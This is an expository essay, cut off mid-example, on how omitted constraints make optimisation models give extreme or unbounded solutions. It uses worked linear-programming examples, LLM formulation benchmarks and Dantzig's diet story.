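# Omitted constraints as a source of extreme and unbounded optimiser solutions

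## What an optimisation model is, and what can be missing from it

An optimisation model is a decision problem in mathematical form. It has variables to choose, an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints that every choice must satisfy. Companies and public bodies use such models to plan production, route vehicles, run power systems and invest money. They run the model through a solver, a program that finds the best decision the written model allows.

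A solver uses only what is written in the model, so a limit that everyone takes for granted but nobody wrote down has no effect on its answer. An omitted constraint is a requirement of the real problem that is missing from the model. Leaving one out can lead to an extreme plan that no one could carry out, or to a model in which the objective can be improved without bound.

### The parts of a model

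McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Linear Programming*, a chapter of their textbook, explain the parts with a small workshop. Joe converts plain vans into custom vans, which come in a "fancy" and a "fine" version. A fancy van brings $2,000 of profit and takes 25 hours of labour. A fine van brings $1,700 and takes 20 hours. The shop can work on at most 12 vans a week and has 280 hours of labour. Write x for the number of fancy vans and y for the number of fine ones, and the model is:

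- maximise 2,000x + 1,700y
- subject to x + y ≤ 12 (capacity)
- 25x + 20y ≤ 280 (labour)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 (no negative vans)

The unknowns x and y are the variables, and the numbers that multiply them, such as 2,000 or 25, are coefficients. The first line is the objective, and the other lines are constraints. The last constraint looks superfluous to a person, because the number of vans converted can't be negative, but without it the model would allow negative values.

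The feasible region is the set of all decisions that satisfy every written constraint. In Joe's case it is a four-sided figure, and because the model is linear, we can find the best plan by comparing the corners. Making no vans earns nothing, 12 fine vans earn $20,400, and 11.2 fancy vans earn $22,400. The best corner is 8 fancy and 4 fine vans, which earn $22,800. That plan uses all 12 places and all 280 hours, so the capacity and labour constraints are binding, meaning the plan exactly reaches their limits. The conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 are slack, meaning the plan does not reach their limits. One more hour of labour would raise the best profit by $60, and one more place in the shop would raise it by $500. These amounts are the shadow prices of the two constraints.

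In *Modeling Summary*, McCarl and Spreen (1997) describe not only upper limits but also constraints that set minimum requirements, balance supply and demand, or fix ratios, such as four tyres for every car a manufacturer sells.

Joe's model is linear because each van of a given type adds the same profit and uses the same labour however many he converts, and because these contributions add up. A linear model also permits fractions, so the answer of 8 and 4 is whole only by luck. With 278 hours of labour instead of 280, the best decision would be 7.6 fancy and 4.4 fine vans, for $22,680. Rounding to 8 and 4 would exceed the labour limit by two hours, and the best plan in whole vans is 7 and 5, for $22,500. To get that plan from a solver, the modeller has to restrict x and y to whole values, which makes the problem one of integer programming. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse,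 can be modelled with binary variables, which take only the values 0 and 1. Conditions on a variable's sign, range or type are also constraints, because they remove decisions from the feasible region.

McCarl and Spreen set out the assumptions behind any linear model. One is that the constraints identify every limit that resources, technology and the outside world place on the variables, so that any choice satisfying all the constraints is admissible. Joe's model has no constraint on paint, so anyone who uses it assumes, knowingly or not, that paint never runs short.

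### What a solver can report

O'Reilly's *Interpreting and using the solution of a linear programming model* lists three possible outcomes for a linear model, apart from clerical errors. The model may be solvable, in which case the solver reports an optimal decision. It may be infeasible, meaning that no decision satisfies all its constraints. Joe's model would be infeasible if he had promised a customer 13 vans a week, because he has capacity for only 12. Or the model may be unbounded, meaning that the objective can improve without end and no best decision exists. Joe's model would be unbounded if it had neither the capacity nor the labour limit, since every further van adds profit.

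Solvers report when a problem is infeasible or unbounded. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, lists separate status codes for a problem that "appears to be infeasible" and one that "appears to be unbounded". An infeasible model usually indicates a mistake in the formulation, which the modeller then looks for.

Omitting a constraint cannot make a feasible model infeasible, because it removes no decision from the feasible region and may add some. It can, however, hide a real contradiction. Without the capacity limit, the solver would return a plan for Joe's 13 vans that the shop could not carry out. An omitted constraint therefore either leads the solver to report an unbounded model or has no visible effect on the status. In the second case the solver reports "optimal", which is true of the model it received.

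### From a description in words to a decision

Formulation means turning a description in words into an optimisation model, and the resulting model is also called a formulation. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work has traditionally been divided between a stakeholder who explains the task and its business rules, specialists who interpret them, experts in operations research (the mathematical study of decisions) who write the model, and programmers who put it into solver code.

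Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this. In the approach that *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as the state of the art, the language model translates the text into variables, an objective and constraints, and then writes code that calls a solver. The solver's answer then informs a decision. Chen and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was writing the constraints rather than understanding the problem.

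A requirement can be missing before the language model starts work, because the problem description never states it. People leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and a requirement omitted for this reason is called an implicit constraint. Some tests require language models to recover what the prose does not spell out in mathematical terms. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks from the operations research literature, supplies a description without mathematical notation and withholds the formulation. A checker then tests the program's answer against every hard constraint and every restriction on the values a variable may take.

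The description may also state a requirement that the formulation omits. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, document a problem of choosing tour packages at the lowest cost, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. A small language model left both quality requirements out of its formulation and code. The cheapest plan was then to run no tours, at a cost of zero. With the requirements restored, the best plan costs 16,300.

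Finally, a constraint can be lost between the formulation and the code. Li and colleagues give the example of a production plan over several months, in which each month's closing stock must equal the opening stock plus production minus demand. The formulation contains this equation, but the code never passes it to the solver, so the plan can include stock that was neither produced nor carried over. Someone who reviews only the mathematics will not find the omission.

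In each of these cases, the program can run normally and return an answer even though its model doesn't match the problem described. The failure is silent, and whether anyone notices it depends on the final check. Researchers working on language models usually use optimal-value matching, which scores a formulation as correct when its optimal objective value equals the reference answer (Chen and colleagues allow a relative error of just under 0.1%). Li and colleagues consider this too weak, because a formulation can reach the right value while missing a constraint that is slack at the optimum.

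### Three kinds of omitted constraint

The most familiar omitted constraint is a capacity limit. Suppose a retailer has several warehouses and wants to supply its customers as cheaply as possible. If the model does not limit how much each warehouse can hold or ship, the cheapest warehouse may supply every customer, in any volume.

A missing condition on a variable's sign or type is harder to notice, because the variable has the right name and appears in the right places. In a model that decides which warehouses to open, the variable should be 0 or 1. Without that restriction, the solver may open 0.4 of a warehouse, which has no business meaning. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that without a sign condition, negative shipments can cancel other quantities in the arithmetic, although a negative delivery is impossible.

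The third kind is common-sense requirements, which are the hardest to list in advance. An airline's roster may put a crew on every flight and respect the connection times, but end a crew's duty at an airport it cannot get home from. A planner would assume without being told that crews start from their base and return to it. Li and colleagues note that such errors often stay hidden because the objective value and flight coverage still look good.

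Software protects against only some of these omissions. According to the documentation of Gurobi, a commercial solver, a variable without explicit bounds has a lower bound of zero and an infinite upper bound. This default rules out negative numbers of vans in Joe's model, but it does not add the limit set by the size of his workshop. It can also wrongly exclude valid solutions when a variable should be allowed to take negative values, such as the gap between actual and planned output.

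Adding every plausible restriction does not solve the problem either. *OptiMind* (2025) records language models that required production quantities to be whole numbers where the problem allowed fractions, which shrinks the feasible region and can worsen the best value. It proposes requiring whole numbers only when the problem explicitly calls for them. That is sensible for flour or fuel, but harder to apply to Joe's vans, because his description never says that vans come in whole units. An answer of 7.6 vans makes no sense if every van must leave the shop by Friday, but it is reasonable if the last one can wait until Monday. Whether a constraint is missing depends on the real problem, and the written description may not include the details needed to decide.

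### Omissions and wrong numbers

Omitted constraints are one of several sources of bad plans. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, warn that a model can have a mathematically consistent optimum that makes no sense in the real world. They list the causes, without ranking them, as omitted constraints or variables, errors in estimating coefficients, algebraic errors, and misplaced coefficients.

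There is some reason to treat omitted constraints separately from other modelling errors. A wrong coefficient in a constraint usually moves or tilts a boundary of the feasible region, whereas an omission removes the boundary. Modellers also routinely check doubtful numbers with sensitivity analysis, in which they vary a number and see how the best decision changes, but a missing constraint gives them no number to vary.

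But wrong numbers can also produce extreme solutions. McCarl and Spreen build a farm model with a deliberate error, a yield of 1,000 pounds of pork per hog. The optimal plan sells 3.6 million pounds of pork and gives corn a shadow price of $24 a bushel, although the farm can sell corn for only $2.50. Nothing is missing from the model as they present it. Its land constraint stops the plan from growing further, but only at an unrealistic level.

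So the textbook list leaves open whether, and when, an omission is worse than a wrong number. The answer may well depend on the size of the numerical error and on which remaining constraint, if any, limits the plan when one is missing.

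## A factory plan with each limit deleted and each number misread

On a small enough problem we can compare a missing constraint with a wrong number by hand. Take an invented workshop that makes tables and chairs. A table earns $40 and takes two hours of labour and one board of wood. A chair earns $30 and takes one hour and one board. Each week the workshop has 100 hours and 80 boards, and its customers buy at most 40 tables. With x tables and y chairs, the model is:

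- maximise 40x + 30y
- subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (labour)
- x + y ≤ 80 (wood)
- x ≤ 40 (table demand)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The feasible region has five corners. Making nothing earns $0, 40 tables alone earn $1,600, 40 tables with 20 chairs earn $2,200, and 80 chairs alone earn $2,400. The best corner is 20 tables and 60 chairs, which earns $2,600. This plan uses all the labour and wood, and makes 20 fewer tables than the demand limit allows.

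Valuing each hour at $10 and each board at $20 also confirms the optimum, without listing corners. At these values, a table uses $40 worth of resources and a chair uses $30 worth, which is exactly what they earn. So no plan can earn more than the week's whole supply is worth, which is 100 × $10 + 80 × $20 = $2,600. These two values are the shadow prices. With one extra hour, the workshop would make 21 tables and 59 chairs for $2,610. With one extra board, it would make 19 tables and 62 chairs for $2,620. The demand limit has a shadow price of zero.

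### Misreading the numbers

If someone misreads the profit on a table, the best plan stays the same as long as the figure used is between $30 and $60. Labour is fully used, so the workshop can make one more table only by giving up two chairs, which is worthwhile only if a table earns more than $60. A chair takes the same wood as a table and less labour, so the workshop could also replace a table with a chair, but this is worthwhile only if a table earns less than $30. The reported profit will still be wrong (a table profit of $60 gives a reported $3,000).

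If the table profit is misread as $66, the plan changes to 40 tables and 20 chairs. The solver reports a profit of $3,240, but the workshop earns $2,200, which is $400 less than under the best plan. A misreading of $660 or $66,000 gives the same plan, because the demand limit caps tables at 40. Any figure under $30 leads to 80 chairs, which earn $200 less than the best plan. So no misreading of this number can cost the workshop more than $400, or about 15% of its best profit.

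This flat-then-jump pattern is general in linear models. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on predicting the inputs to an optimisation model, Liu (2026) shows that the loss stays constant while the same corner remains optimal under the misread profits, and can jump when another corner becomes optimal. The workshop could enter all its profits in cents without harm, because multiplying every profit by the same factor doesn't change the best plan. But entering only the table profit in cents would bring back the plan for 40 tables and 20 chairs.

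If someone instead misreads the labour limit of 100 hours as 110, the plan changes to 30 tables and 50 chairs, with a reported profit of $2,700, and the workshop runs 10 hours short. If they misread it as 90, the plan is 10 tables and 70 chairs. The workshop can carry that out, but it earns $2,500 and leaves 10 hours unused. In both cases the reported profit changes by $100, which is 10 hours at the shadow price of $10 an hour.

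### Deleting the limits

Now keep every number right and delete limits instead, one or two at a time.

| Deleted limit | Tables, chairs | Reported profit | In the real workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 20, 60 | $2,600 | The right plan |
| Wood | 0, 100 | $3,000 | 20 boards short (25% over) |
| Labour | 40, 40 | $2,800 | 20 hours short (20% over) |
| Demand and wood | 0, 100 | $3,000 | 20 boards short |
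| Demand and labour | 80, 0 | $3,200 | 60 hours short, 40 tables unsold |
| Wood and labour | No best plan | Unbounded | Nothing to carry out |

Deleting the demand limit has no effect, because the plan was already well below it. Without the wood limit, labour is scarce, and an hour of it earns $30 in chairs but only $20 in tables, so the plan makes only chairs. Without the labour limit, wood is scarce, and a board earns more in a table than in a chair, so the plan makes as many tables as customers will buy and uses the remaining boards for chairs.

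In each of the finite cases, a remaining constraint limits production, so deletions can't be judged one at a time. The demand limit looks superfluous in the first row, but once the labour limit has been deleted, deleting the demand limit too doubles the number of tables to 80. If the wood and labour limits are both deleted, nothing restricts the number of chairs.

The loss from deleting a single limit depends on what the workshop does when it runs out of wood or time. If it starts on 100 chairs and stops when the wood is gone, it makes 80 chairs and earns $2,400, which is $200 less than it could have earned. If it follows the plan for 40 tables and 40 chairs and builds the tables first, time runs out after 20 chairs, and it earns $2,200. Misreading the table profit as $66 leads to the same 40 tables and 20 chairs and the same $400 loss, so on this accounting a single omission is no worse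 than a single bad number. The omission becomes worse if the workshop has already signed contracts for 100 chairs, because it then has to find wood for the other 20.

Deleting a limit is reliably more deceptive than misreading a number in one respect. A deletion removes no plan from the feasible region, so the reported value can only stay the same or improve. A manager who compared the reports of $2,600 and $3,000 would prefer the defective model. A misread number, such as the 90-hour entry, can move the value in either direction, and a disappointing result sometimes prompts someone to check. Zhang and colleagues recorded the same effect of omission in a problem that minimises cost, where the tour-package plan had a cost of zero.

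### A missing sign condition

Suppose the workshop also has an old design for stools. A stool loses $5 and takes one hour and one board. If z is the number of stools, the objective becomes 40x + 30y − 5z, and z is added to the left side of the labour and wood constraints. When the model includes z ≥ 0, the best number of stools is zero and the rest of the plan stays the same.

Without that condition, z can be negative. Setting z to −1 adds $5 to the objective and adds an hour and a board to the available resources. Those are just enough for another chair, so each unit decrease in z adds $35 in total. At z = −1,000 the plan has 20 tables, 1,060 chairs and a reported profit of $37,600. Lowering z further raises the profit without limit, so the model is unbounded even though the labour, wood and demand limits are all present and correct.

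McCarl and Spreen explain that a model is unbounded, whatever its numerical values, if it has a variable that brings in revenue and relaxes every constraint it appears in. Unmaking a stool does both. The model would still be unbounded if a stool earned $20, because unmaking it would cost $20 and free the resources for a $30 chair. The same is true for any stool profit below $30. The constraint z ≥ 0 repairs the model, which more careful accounting could not do.

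Whether the omission has any effect also depends on the software. Gurobi sets a lower bound of zero by default, which would supply the missing condition. In MOSEK, another commercial solver, variables without explicit bounds stay fixed at zero, according to the manual page *Debugging infeasibility*. That default would happen to give the right answer for stools, but if the modeller forgot the bounds on chairs, it would rule chairs out and leave a plan of 40 tables worth $1,600.

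### Why the plans are extreme

Every finite plan so far has been a corner, which reflects a general theorem. MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes* state that if a feasible region is not empty and contains no straight line that extends forever in both directions, then either the objective can improve without end or some corner is optimal.

From a point that is not a corner, we can move a little way both forwards and backwards along some line without leaving the region. A linear objective can't get worse in both directions, so we move in one that doesn't make it worse until a new constraint binds, then repeat from there. If no constraint binds and the objective is improving, the model is unbounded. If no constraint binds and the objective is flat along the line, we turn round. Unless the model is unbounded, we end at a corner that is at least as good as the starting point.

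In a model with n variables, at least n constraints bind at a corner. Suppose a company makes 500 products and its model has three resource limits and 500 sign conditions. At most three of the binding constraints can be resource limits, so at least 497 are sign conditions, each of which holds one product's quantity at zero. Some best plan therefore makes at most three products and puts the company's whole capacity into them. If the modeller omits one of the resource limits, the maximum falls to two.

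This explains why a plan with a missing limit tends to be extreme rather than slightly too large. In the workshop, deleting the demand and wood limits leaves only labour, and the plan makes only chairs, while deleting the demand and labour limits leaves only wood, and the plan makes only tables. A linear model has no built-in reward for variety or moderation, so if a company wants a varied plan, the variety usually has to come from the constraints.

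### A test for unbounded models

We can state exactly when a model is unbounded if we write it in the general form "maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b". The list of decisions is x, the list of profits is c, and c·x is the sum of each decision multiplied by its profit. Each row of A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and b holds the limits. Sign conditions count as rows too, since y ≥ 0 is the same as −y ≤ 0.

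A feasible linear model is unbounded exactly when some direction d satisfies Ad ≤ 0 and c·d > 0. A direction is a list of changes to the variables, such as "one more chair and one fewer table". The first condition means moving in that direction never brings the plan closer to any limit, and the second means each step raises profit.

If such a direction exists, we can start from any feasible plan and keep moving in that direction. The lecture slides *LP geometry* describe this path as a half-line contained in the region, along which the profit rises by c·d with every step. The converse follows from Farkas' lemma, a classical result. If no such direction exists, the lemma guarantees that we can give each constraint a price of zero or more so that the resources each product uses are worth exactly what it earns. Writing u for the list of prices, we get c·x = u·Ax ≤ u·b for every feasible plan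 x, so the profit cannot exceed u·b. In the workshop example, these prices were $10 per hour and $20 per board.

With the wood and labour limits deleted, the direction "one more chair" passes the test, because no remaining constraint limits chairs and each one adds $30. In the stool model, the direction is "one fewer stool". Solvers can report the direction they find, which helps a modeller trace the missing limit. One MOSEK example has seven variables, four of which move together, and each step along the direction adds 100 to the objective. Few people would spot that direction by reading the equations.

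The test does not use the limits in b. If someone types 8 million boards instead of 80, the plan may change a great deal, but a bounded model stays bounded. A bounded, feasible model can become unbounded only if a row is missing or a coefficient in A or c is wrong.

Wrong limits can be harder to notice than missing ones. If someone types an extra zero in both the labour limit and the wood limit, the best plan becomes 40 tables and 760 chairs, for $24,400, and the solver reports "optimal". If they had deleted both limits instead, the solver would have reported an unbounded model and someone would have looked for the mistake.

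A model can have an unbounded feasible region and still have a finite optimum. Deleting only the condition x ≥ 0 from the original workshop makes the region unbounded, because the plan can keep replacing tables with chairs after the number of tables falls below zero. Each replacement gains $30 and loses $40, so the best plan is still 20 tables and 60 chairs. The University of Baltimore's *Tools for LP Modeling Validation* gives another small example.

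But if the table profit is also misread as $25 in the model without x ≥ 0, each replacement gains $5, so the model becomes unbounded and has no optimal plan. With x ≥ 0 in place, the same misreading loses only $200 of profit. Omitting x ≥ 0 loses nothing when the table profit is correct.

We need to check only a few directions to tell whether a model is unbounded. *Finding extreme rays in CPLEX* (2010), a blog post on a commercial solver, calls directions that never leave the region recession directions, and calls those that are not mixtures of others extreme directions. Lecture notes from Carleton University state that, for a non-empty region with at least one corner, the model is unbounded exactly when one of the extreme directions improves the objective. Without x ≥ 0, the workshop has two extreme directions, which are giving up a table and replacing a table with a chair. The first raises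 profit only if tables lose money, and the second only if a table earns less than a chair. Notes from ZIB, a mathematical research institute in Berlin, add that the simplex method, a standard algorithm that moves from corner to corner, finds an improving extreme direction whenever it detects an unbounded model.

### How much a wrong profit can cost

The misread table profit could never cost the workshop more than $400. For linear models in general, we can bound the loss from wrong objective coefficients by the size of the error and the size of the feasible region. Let c be the true profits and ĉ the misread ones. Let x* be the best plan under c, and x̂ the plan that the solver returns under ĉ. The loss is c·(x* − x̂), and

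c·(x* − x̂) = (c − ĉ)·(x* − x̂) + ĉ·(x* − x̂)

≤ (c − ĉ)·(x* − x̂) ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ × ‖x* − x̂‖.

The first inequality holds because x̂ is the best plan under ĉ, so ĉ·(x* − x̂) cannot be positive. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where double bars mean length. Both plans lie in the feasible region, so the distance between them is at most the region's diameter, the greatest distance between any two feasible plans. The loss is therefore at most the size of the error times the diameter.

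Liu proves the same bound for problems that minimise cost. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a version for averages, in which the average loss is at most 2B times the average prediction error, where B is the greatest size a feasible decision can have.

For the table profit of $66, the error is $26 and the diameter is about 89, the distance between 40 tables alone and 80 chairs alone. The bound is therefore about $2,300, far above the actual loss of $400. The intermediate step gives a tighter bound of 26 × 20 = $520, because only the table profit is wrong and the two plans differ by 20 tables.

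When a limit is missing, the diameter in this guarantee stays the same or grows, and for some deletions it becomes infinite, as it did when x ≥ 0 was missing. Deleting the demand limit has a milder effect. On its own, that deletion costs nothing, while misreading the profit per table as $66 costs $400. With both errors, the solver's plan is 50 tables and no chairs, with a reported profit of $3,300. The plan would actually earn $2,000 if customers bought all the tables, but they buy only 40, so the workshop earns $1,600, which is $1,000 less than the best plan would earn.

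So a missing limit can multiply the harm that wrong numbers do. I don't think the bound shows more than that, because it concerns the worst case, and two errors can also offset each other. With the wood limit deleted and the table profit misread as $66, the plan is 40 tables and 20 chairs. This uses only 60 boards, and the workshop can carry it out. Correcting the table profit alone would change the plan to 100 chairs, and the workshop would run out of wood.

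Small errors in the profits also do less harm on average than in the worst case. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that when the true costs vary smoothly from case to case, the average loss from a small error grows with the square of that error. A small error changes the plan only if two corners nearly tie under the true costs, and then the wrong corner is only slightly worse.

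Suppose the workshop's true profit per table is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $70, and a clerk always reads it $2 too high. The plan changes only when the true profit is between $58 and $60, which happens one time in ten. The change costs $20 on average, so the average loss over all cases is $2. If the clerk reads the profit $4 too high, the plan changes one time in five at an average cost of $40, so the average loss is $8, four times as much. In experiments on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues measured exponents between 1.980 and 2.016, where exact squaring would give 2.

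All these results assume that the feasible region is bounded and that the model describes it correctly. An omitted constraint breaks the second assumption and sometimes the first. The results also don't cover wrong numbers in the constraints. Liu treats those separately, as the harder case, because a plan that satisfies the expected limits may violate the ones that occur. The workshop whose model lists 110 hours when only 100 are available has this problem, and the cost of the error depends on the price of overtime, which is not in the model.

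### Wrong numbers that act as omissions

A misread limit often has the same effect as a deleted one, although the comparison so far has treated them separately. If the wood limit reads 100 boards or more, the best plan is 100 chairs, because labour limits production to that number. Typing 100 or 800 instead of 80 therefore has the same effect as deleting the wood limit. For labour the threshold is 120 hours, so an overstatement of 25% in the wood limit or 20% in the labour limit is enough to make it irrelevant to the plan.

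Errors in the coefficients can have the same effect as deleting a constraint. If someone enters one hour of labour per table instead of two, the labour constraint becomes x + y ≤ 100. The wood limit already keeps x + y at or below 80, so the plan is the same as if the labour limit had been deleted. If someone enters 0 for the wood in a chair, the plan is 100 chairs, as if the wood limit were absent. If the chair's labour is also entered as 0, the model is unbounded even though it still contains every constraint, so a reviewer who only counted the constraints would miss the errors.

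Reversing an inequality can also have the same effect as deleting the constraint. With the wood constraint written as x + y ≥ 80, the best plan is again 100 chairs. In general, if the best plan without a limit exceeds that limit, it satisfies the reversed constraint and is therefore also a best plan for the reversed model. The University of Baltimore notes advise anyone with an unbounded model to look for missing constraints, wrong inequality directions and numerical errors.

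A misread number can also rule out a good plan, which a deleted limit never does. If someone types 8 boards instead of 80, the plan becomes eight tables, worth $320, and the workshop gives up $2,280 of the profit it could have made. No other single error in the example loses as much money on a plan the workshop can carry out. However, a manager used to profits of about $2,600 would probably question a report of $320, and might be happy to accept one of $3,000.

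A missing constraint therefore does not always do more damage than a wrong number. A wrong number that loosens a binding limit is dangerous in the same way as an omission, because deleting a limit is the extreme case of loosening it. How far the plan then moves depends on the next limit.

### When it is safe to delete a slack limit

Deleting the demand limit left the plan unchanged. In a linear model, deleting a constraint that is slack at the best plan always leaves that plan optimal. If the deletion made a better plan available, a small enough step from the old plan towards the better one would improve the objective and satisfy all the other constraints without using up the room under the deleted one. That step would therefore have been possible before the deletion, so the old plan could not have been the best.

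In a feasible linear model with d variables and a finite optimum, we can drop all but d well-chosen constraints without changing the optimal value, according to the mathematical survey *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017). The workshop model has two variables, and the labour and wood limits are enough to fix its optimum. We could drop the other three constraints at once, the demand limit and both sign conditions, and still get 20 tables and 60 chairs.

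Optimal-value matching can therefore miss several omissions at once. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that testing a formulation on changed data cannot detect a missing constraint that never binds on that data.

The rule also doesn't cover ties between plans. Suppose a table really earns $60. Then 20 tables with 60 chairs earn $3,000, and so do 40 tables with 20 chairs. Without the demand limit, 50 tables and no chairs would also earn $3,000. The optimal value hasn't changed, but the solver may return a plan with ten tables too many.

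Modellers often include limits that turn out to be slack. *Techniques for Removing Nonbinding Constraints and Extraneous Variables from Linear Programming* attributes this to a fear of leaving out necessary ones, and notes that the extra limits add computation. The fear seems reasonable to me. The demand limit has no effect when a table earns $40, but at $66 it keeps the plan from making more tables than the workshop can sell.

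The rule fails when variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a lift can carry three tonnes and each machine weighs two. Loading as many machines as possible means maximising x subject to 2x ≤ 3, where x is a whole number. The best answer is one machine, which leaves a tonne to spare, so the weight limit is slack. Yet deleting the limit makes the model unbounded. The proof above fails here because it relies on taking a very small step, and there is no whole number between one and two.

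The survey's count also changes when some variables must be whole numbers. With k whole-number variables and d continuous ones, a feasible model may need as many as 2^k(d + 1) − 1 constraints to fix its optimal value. That is up to ten constraints for ten continuous variables and up to 1,023 for ten whole-number variables. Spare room under a limit is therefore weak evidence that a model with whole-number variables can do without it. To find out, a modeller has to delete the limit and solve the model again.

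## Dantzig's computer-planned diet

In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented the simplex method a few years earlier, used a linear model to plan his own weight-loss diet. The model lacked several limits on what a person can eat and contained at least one wrong number. Dantzig (1990) described the results day by day in *The Diet Problem*, in enough detail to tell the two kinds of error apart.

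### The Stigler diet

Dantzig adapted a model by the economist George Stigler. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) looked for the lowest cost at which an average person could get enough calories, protein, minerals and vitamins. He had prices for 77 foods and nine daily requirements, such as 3,000 calories and 70 grams of protein. Garille and Gass (2001) write the model as minimising cX subject to AX ≥ b and X ≥ 0, with the food prices in c and the daily requirements in b.

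Stigler knew of no method for solving such a problem exactly. He found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices by eliminating and combining foods. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators tried the new simplex method on the same data and reached the minimum of $39.69 after about 120 person-days of work.

The model puts no upper limit on any food or nutrient. GAMS's *Stigler's Nutrition Model*, a coded version with 20 of the foods, contains only the nine minimums and the condition that no quantity is negative. It still has a finite optimum because the objective is to minimise cost, and buying more of any food raises the cost.

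The resulting diet is cheap and monotonous. With the prices and nutrient contents in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, the cheapest plan for one day costs 11 cents and consists of about a pound of dried navy beans, four-fifths of a pound of flour, five ounces of cabbage, an ounce of spinach and a sliver of beef liver. It supplies about 60 milligrams of iron, five times the requirement, which the model allows because it has no maximum for iron. Including more requirements adds only a little variety, since a corner has few non-zero variables. Bassi (1976) used 16 requirements and got a diet of seven foods, with more than 21 ounces of flour a day.

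Stigler deliberately left out taste and variety. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's explanation of why the low-cost diets of professional dieticians cost two or three times as much as his. The dieticians allowed for palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods, whereas Stigler wanted to isolate the cost of nutrition. He added that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

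### Vinegar, bouillon, bran and molasses

After Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, his doctor told him to lose weight. He expanded the list to more than 500 foods and required the diet to stay under 1,500 calories a day. He had no interest in saving money and thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so he changed the objective to maximising the feeling of fullness. He measured this by the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He ran the model on RAND's IBM 701 computer and asked his wife Anne to cook whatever diet it produced.

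The first solution was a slightly odd but conceivable list of foods, plus 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The next day's diet looked plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast, had to spit it out, and set a limit of three cubes a day. The third diet included two pounds of bran a day. Anne thought this would put him in hospital or worse, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. The fourth was almost the same as the third, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran.

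At that point Anne lost patience. She used some good ideas from the computer's menus in a diet of her own, on which Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

Retellings of the story, including one by Dantzig himself, give other numbers. In *George Dantzig*, he told his interviewer, Lustig, that the first diet had "a couple of gallons" of vinegar and that he settled on two bouillon cubes a day. He also said that a version by his friend Andrew Vazsonyi did not match his memory. The textbook chapter *Optimized Diet* puts the vinegar at several litres and says only that the truth of the story is "not entirely out of the question".

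The 1990 article is the fullest account in Dantzig's own words, but some of its quantities are hard to reconcile with the calorie limit. Five hundred gallons of vinegar would fit under 1,500 calories only if each gallon had no more than three calories, and real vinegar has several hundred per gallon. Two pounds of ordinary molasses would contain about 2,200 calories, according to Google's table. Either Dantzig's food data had more errors than the one he mentions, or he remembered the amounts loosely after almost forty years. His explanation of what went wrong does not depend on the exact amounts.

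### A wrong number and a missing limit

The computer's diet included vinegar because Dantzig's data source listed it as a weak acid with a water content of zero, although it is almost entirely water. A pound of vinegar therefore counted as a pound of dry food. If vinegar is 95% water, it should have counted as a twentieth of a pound.

The large quantity of vinegar resulted from a missing limit as well as the wrong number. Sugar really is dry, but it has too many calories to dominate the diet. Vinegar has few calories, and the model had no other limit to keep it to a sensible amount, so the missing limit multiplied the error, as in the workshop. With a limit of one cup a day, the same wrong entry could have added only a cup of vinegar to the diet. If the data had given vinegar no calories and no other constraint had restricted it, the model would have been unbounded, and there would have been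 no optimal diet.

Dantzig took vinegar off the list, which has the same effect as an upper limit of zero. He could instead have repaired the model by correcting vinegar's water content. Removing it was a reasonable choice for one food, but it would not have helped with any other food whose water content was wrong.

The problem with the bouillon cubes was purely that the model had no maximum for salt. Dantzig reports no error in their data, and bouillon cubes really are dry and low in calories. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements didn't include a salt limit, since too much salt is surely dangerous. The doctor replied that it wasn't necessary, because most people had enough sense not to consume too much.

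This is a plain example of an implicit constraint. The doctor had a point, because the requirements were there to keep people from eating too little of something, and people who eat ordinary meals don't need a rule against 200 bouillon cubes. Stigler's model had no salt limit either, but this did no harm because adding food beyond what the requirements called for would only have raised the cost he was minimising. Dantzig kept the same kind of requirements but reversed the objective, so that more food was better. A list of constraints that is adequate for one objective can therefore be dangerously incomplete for another.

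A model that minimises cost can still need upper limits. *Optimized Diet* describes an invented restaurant that must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes as cheaply as possible, using carrots, cabbage and a stock of old pickled cucumbers. Because the cucumbers are probably unsaleable, the model prices them at only €0.15 a kilogram. The cheapest solution puts 290 grams of pickled cucumber in every dish, and the chapter suggests adding a maximum.

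One could also blame Dantzig's objective. Dry weight is a poor measure of fullness, and the second pound of bran surely adds less fullness than the first. A linear model can represent these diminishing returns by giving the first few ounces of bran a high fullness score and later ounces lower ones. *Upper Bounded Variables in Linear Programming* (Dantzig and Johnson, 1957) does the equivalent for rising costs by splitting a variable into pieces, each with its own upper bound and a higher unit cost than the one before. Scoring bran this way might have produced a more varied menu, but it would not have made the salt safe, because even a perfect measure of fullness leaves out salt's harm.

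### Why bran gave way to molasses

A small constructed example shows why limiting one food led to a large amount of another. Suppose the only foods are bran, molasses and potatoes, with invented figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A 100-gram portion of bran has 150 calories and 90 grams of dry weight. The same portion of molasses has 150 calories and 75 grams of dry weight, and a portion of potatoes has 75 calories and 20 grams. With b, m and p as the numbers of portions, the model is:

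- maximise 90b + 75m + 20p
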